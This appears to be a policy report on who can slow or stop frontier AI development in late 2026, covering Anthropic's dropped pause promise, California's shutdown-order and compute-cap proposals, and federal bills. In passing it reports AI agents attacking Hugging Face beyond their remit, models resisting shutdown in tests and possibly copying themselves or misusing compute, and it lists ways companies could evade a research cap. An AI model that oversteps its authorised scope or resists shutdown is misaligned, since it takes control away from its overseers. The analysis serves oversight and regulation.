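Until there is a standard, evaluators can at least state how much confidence their work supports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's three-week trial would probably rank near the bottom. METR's work inside Anthropic is closer to continuous checking, but six people who can't see the model's architecture would struggle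 to rule out deception by the company.

### A test for "independently assessed"

When a company describes a system as independently assessed, a reader can ask:

1. Which claim did the evaluator check, and on which version of the model?
2. Did the evaluator have at least the access in the table above, and enough time to find gaps in it?
3. Did the company announce the evaluation before it knew the result?
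4. Could the company have blocked the report, and does the report say whether redactions affected the conclusion?
5. Does the published evidence support the conclusion, or must readers take the evaluator's word for it?
6. If the evaluator found a fault, has anyone outside the company checked the repair?

Suppose the company in the weekend example announces that outside experts have found its system safe for three-day runs. The experts tested the internal model for a week but saw no logs of real use, and the company approved what they wrote. Their assessment is evidence of how the model behaved in that week's tests, but not that the agents stay within their authorised scope in real use. Readers also can't tell whether another team reached a different conclusion.

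The answers matter less when a finding goes against the company's interests. OpenAI controlled almost everything about the publication of its summer trial, yet the summary still described weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Readers can take that finding seriously because the company had reason to prefer a better one. Its unverified claims about the repairs warrant more caution.

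## Deciding who can slow or stop development

An outside evaluator can find a serious fault in a system but can't shut it down. As of December 2026, that decision still belongs mainly to the company, though several governments and lawmakers want a say in it.

### Authority inside the company

An engineer with the right permissions can end a training run in minutes. Normally only senior management or the board can stop a whole line of research, because doing so means missing release dates and leaving expensive processors idle.

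After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had still not settled which of them should have the final say.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have one power that resembles a veto. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, both must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from competitors' models. The policy doesn't require their approval if Anthropic justifies its decision by the absolute risk alone. Williams and Freund suggest that the board should also have to approve any model above a certain capability level before Anthropic deploys it, which version 3.0 did not require.

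The Trust's larger power is to choose directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust would eventually elect a majority of the board, although a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without its consent. Trustees could replace directors who ignored a danger, and the new directors could replace the chief executive. But that would probably take weeks, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days.

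A company could make its board more useful in an emergency by making a system easier to pause than to restart. Any of several named people could pause the system immediately and would then tell the board within a day. In serious cases, only the board could approve a restart.

Commercial pressure affects how willing anyone is to use these powers. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, so investors can now react to a pause within minutes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares dipped below their $83 offer price in the following days, then rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on 30 November, when the company announced that it had delayed training its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors welcome caution, and a delay of weeks costs much less than a halt of a year. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the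 law lets its directors accept a loss for the sake of safety but doesn't require them to.

The market can reward safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He finds that after a few of these conversations, rivals become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this approach but suspects that some recruits name a practice mainly to fit in, and objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes others to race too.

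### The promise to pause

In its old policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. But a footnote in the first version let the company loosen its own rules in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

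Anthropic gave three reasons when it dropped the promise in February 2026. First, it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone; RAND describes its top level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead.

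Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could lower them if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower level and will add the stricter safeguards if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is more effective than its own and costs about the same. A few commitments don't depend on what others do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

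Williams and Freund think openly dropping the promise was better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given the company a reason to understate the risk its models added. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have led to a pause.

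Critics mainly object that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risk. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible warning because Anthropic would have had to give something up, and that governments will be less alarmed by a Risk Report that describes a serious danger while the company continues. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. And if the problem is that no company can stop alone, they think Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

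Anthropic partly answered the last criticism in November, when Amodei called for binding law. It also delayed a training run that month, though no promise required it to. But the people who chose that delay can end it at any time. The old promise, even with its exception, gave staff and outsiders a standard to hold them to.

### Illustration: two companies that would both rather slow down

Suppose two companies compete for $100 billion of future profit. Each can slow down to finish its safety work, or it can race. If they make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one races, it gets 80%. The chance of a disaster that destroys all the profit is 5% if both slow down, 12% if one races and 20% if both race. The table shows each company's expected profit.

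| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: $47.5 billion; B: $47.5 billion | A: $17.6 billion; B: $70.4 billion |
| **A races** | A: $70.4 billion; B: $17.6 billion | A: $40 billion; B: $40 billion |

Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and expect $40 billion each, although each would expect $47.5 billion if both slowed down. The table also leaves out the harm the disaster would do to everyone else, which strengthens the case for slowing down.

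Suppose the two companies agree to slow down and let inspectors in. If the inspectors catch one company racing soon enough, the other starts racing too, and the company that cheated can expect only $40 billion. Cheating is then profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below about 75%. If the company that cheated also has to pay a $20 billion fine, that threshold falls to about 45%. A fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's SB 53, would make almost no difference.

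Verification has to be very good if it is the only protection, but imperfect inspection is enough if the penalty for violations is large. Anthropic's current policy also needs verification, because the company can match its rivals' safeguards only if it knows what they are.

### From the September essay to the November delay

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

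TRT Haber's *Califronia yapay zeka modelleri için kapatma düğmesi talimatı verdi* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Their support did not commit them to a common speed. The first step had the clearest results, with Anthropic and OpenAI bringing in outside evaluators that autumn.

Companies continued to release models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. These continued releases are roughly what the two-company example predicts when nobody can check or penalise a rival.

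On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Diario TI adds that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and that the company fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

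Critics objected most to Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. The rule exempts safety work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that dangerous AI is six generations away once recursive self-improvement takes off. The rule would then add 14 days per generation, or 84 days in total. He compares Amodei to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows slightly when he should stop.

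Amodei calls the rule a "first small step" and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period. The effect of a longer wait depends on how often a company finishes new models. Suppose it finishes a frontier model every six weeks. With a 14-day wait, its researchers use the older model for two weeks and the new one for the other four. With a 60-day wait, the next model is finished 18 days before they may use the current one, so no model can help build its immediate successor. If the company finished a model every six months, a 60-day wait would still leave researchers four months to use each model to help build the next.

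The exemption for safety work could also weaken the rule. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it makes the model a better researcher too. Someone outside Anthropic would have to check how it classifies such work.

Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block training, internal use and release when the risk is unacceptable. He also wants companies to assess the risk whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. These proposals would cover the period before release, which most existing rules do not, but he doesn't specify the capability levels at which a regulator should step in.

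### California's proposals

The most detailed government plan comes from California. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it in September through Executive Order N-9-26 (2026), and the state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, summarises the recommendations. These include state safety standards, independent oversight, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, all of which need new legislation.

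State-licensed evaluators would continuously monitor every large developer and give the state their unredacted findings. Wiblin, who supports the plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that each company would have to prove its own compliance. If it couldn't, a court could forbid further model development until it did. This power may prove more useful than the shutdown power because it would apply before an emergency.

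Part of the framework for this oversight already exists in SB 813 and AB 1405, the bills on private certifiers and AI auditors that Newsom signed in September. The new plan would make the oversight compulsory but leaves open who would choose and pay the evaluators. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want the state to consider assigning the evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

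The plan would also cover companies that SB 53's revenue test leaves out. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) quotes the auditing nonprofit AVERI, which welcomes a recommendation to treat a company as a large developer if it invests enough in AI research, whatever its revenue.

California's proposed emergency shutdown orders would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. An order would take effect at once, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed.

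Under California's proposal, companies would keep the main responsibility for containing their systems, and the state would step in only if they failed or refused to act. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes the plans companies would have to prepare with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. TRT Haber reports that in controlled tests, leading models resisted shutdown commands up to 97% of the time, so a company can't assume that a stopping procedure that worked on an older model will work on a newer one.

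This power would work better against a danger that lasts for days than against a sudden attack. OpenAI's agents finished breaking into Hugging Face before OpenAI found out, so an order from the state would have come too late. The agency also concedes that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. The plan would at least speed up warnings by shortening most reporting deadlines from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring companies to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

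Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Wiblin calculates that a law passed by the normal route in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgent law could apply immediately but would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only simple majorities and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin wants one of the faster routes because he thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible in the summer of 2027.

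The cap on self-improvement is also the part most likely to be dropped. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but he didn't mention the cap in his statement. Wiblin expects companies to challenge any law on the grounds of free speech, California's reach beyond its borders and the right to due process before a shutdown.

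### How a limit on research compute would work

Under the recommendations, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share. In practice, this might take five steps:

1. The legislature defines which companies and which kinds of computing count.
2. Each company sends the state its quarterly report.
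3. A licensed evaluator compares the report with job logs, electricity use and customers' bills.
4. The state decides that the risk is too high and sets a maximum share.
5. The company moves processors to other work, and the evaluator checks that it has done so.

The first step largely determines whether the rest work. Suppose the company in the weekend example uses 100 million processor-hours in a quarter.

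| Use | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45 million |
| Training its next main model | 30 million |
| Experiments that agents design and start | 15 million |
| The agents' own reasoning and coding for research | 5 million |
| Experiments that people design and start | 5 million |

If the law counts only the agents' own reasoning and coding, the company's share is 5%. Counting the experiments they start raises it to 20%, and counting the main training run too, because agents helped write the recipe, raises it to 50%. The middle definition seems best. The narrowest could miss most of the computing in the weekend example, where the system itself might use little processor time while the forty training runs it starts use most of the budget. The broadest would restrict ordinary training as well as research that AI directs.

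With a cap of 10% under the middle definition, the company would have to cut its agents' research from 20 million hours to 10 million. It could try to avoid this in several ways:

- call the experiments "product testing"
- have an employee click "approve" on each one, so that a person appears to have started it
- buy enough processors to use another 100 million hours on customers, so that the same 20 million hours become 10% of the total
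- use the whole quarter's allowance in one month, when it would make up about 30% of the company's computing
- pay an affiliate or another company to run the research.

California could limit the number of hours as well as the share, so that a developer couldn't stay under the cap by increasing its total hours. It could also apply the cap each week, so that a developer couldn't offset a week over the cap with other weeks under it. To prevent developers from moving work to affiliates and contractors, the state would have to count those hours too, including some worked outside California. It is harder to prevent nominal approval, in which an employee signs off on experiments without really deciding whether to run them. An evaluator could ask the employee why she chose an experiment and what result would have made her stop it.

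Random checks would catch crude relabelling. Suppose the company lists 10 million hours of research under customer service, bringing that category's apparent total to 55 million hours. If an evaluator picks 15 jobs at random, with larger jobs more likely to be picked, there is a 95% chance that at least one is mislabelled. This category is also easy to check because genuine customer jobs have customers and bills. If the company hid the hours in its main training run instead, the evaluator would need to understand the code to find them.

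A developer's honest report could also be wrong if its agents use processors without its knowledge. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies build reliable tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. A cap would give companies a legal reason to build those tools.

Even with perfect measurement, the state would not know how much a given cap slows progress. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to finding better software. If agents did all the labour, halving both their labour and their experiments would halve the rate of improvement, while halving only their labour would reduce it by about 29%. A fixed cap would also weaken over time. If algorithms keep improving by a factor of 2.8 a year, as in Anthropic's 2025 estimate, 10 million hours next year could do roughly the work of 28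 million today.

Amodei would instead block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Capability levels track the danger more closely than processor-hours do, but companies have struggled to tell when a model passes one, while processor-hours are recorded. The state could use both, monitoring companies through quarterly reports and using capability tests to decide when to apply the cap.

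If automated research were capped, companies could use their processors for other work. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the US think tank IFP, proposes thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. Once a company passed one, the government would encourage it to move processors and staff to new applications of AI or to making automated research safer. This would make a cap less of a burden, though a company that believes the next model will determine who leads the market would still prefer to keep researching.

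### Federal bills and the Paris declaration

Some members of Congress want to ban the most dangerous AI development. Stan's *Civilizational extinction risk* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill in September that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

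Khanna's bill would let companies resume self-improvement once the safeguards existed, which would give them a reason to help design those safeguards. A permanent ban would instead remove the temptation to declare weak safeguards sufficient. Either ban would need a definition that distinguishes the banned system from agents companies already use, or it would face the same relabelling problem as the compute cap.

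International agreement is much looser. On 9 November, at President Emmanuel Macron's initiative, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, supported a joint call on AI security. Libnanews (2026) reports that developers commit to disclosing known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover misuse and loss of control, and the non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. The French announcement includes no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, so a common limit on research still looks distant.

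| Measure | Type | Status in early December 2026 | Power to slow or stop development |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's November plan | Proposal | Awaits legislation | Shutdown orders, research caps and court orders |
| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | Planned bill | Not law | Ban on self-improving AI until safeguards exist |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Bill | Not law | Permanent ban on superintelligent AI |
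| Amodei's five principles | Proposal | Outline only | Waiting period; regulators can block training, internal use and release |
| Paris call | Declaration | Open to further signatories | Each company plans for interruption; nobody can order it |

### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration wants one national standard in place of state laws like California's. A good argument for this is that models serve the whole country, so a single state's shutdown order could cut off hospitals and businesses elsewhere. Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, also has political reasons to oppose the administration on this. But Congress has not passed a national standard that includes the power to stop dangerous development, and the White House Accord is voluntary. Amodei suggests a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states require more. That would give companies a common baseline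 without leaving the public unprotected until Congress agrees.

China is a harder problem because, if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the most capable systems may end up under the Chinese government, where the United States can't regulate them. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead, so the United States could accept only a few such delays before losing it.

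Amodei's answer is to combine domestic limits with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres, which would slow both sides. A stronger reply is that an American lead is worth little if American developers can't control what they build. That justifies giving up part of the lead to make the next model controllable, though not unlimited delay.

Slowing down could also concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects large companies to use their many lawyers to write the rules and keep smaller rivals out. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made a related argument in 2025 when he criticised Amodei's warnings and said that safe development should happen in the open. Huang's argument could still be right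 even though Nvidia sells the processors that a cap would restrict.

Both risks are real, and lawmakers can limit them. California's plan includes court review, a duty to use the least restrictive measure and an investigation after every shutdown. Amodei would exempt smaller developers entirely. The lack of regulation also concentrates power, because a few executives now decide in private how fast to build systems that could affect everyone. Openness can't solve that problem for models that companies never release.

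The most sympathetic objection is that every month of delay means deaths that faster progress might have prevented. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But a cap on AI research by AI would still let doctors and scientists use existing models, and the processors it frees could run more medical research. Some cures may depend on models that the cap would postpone, and the delay would harm patients who need those cures.
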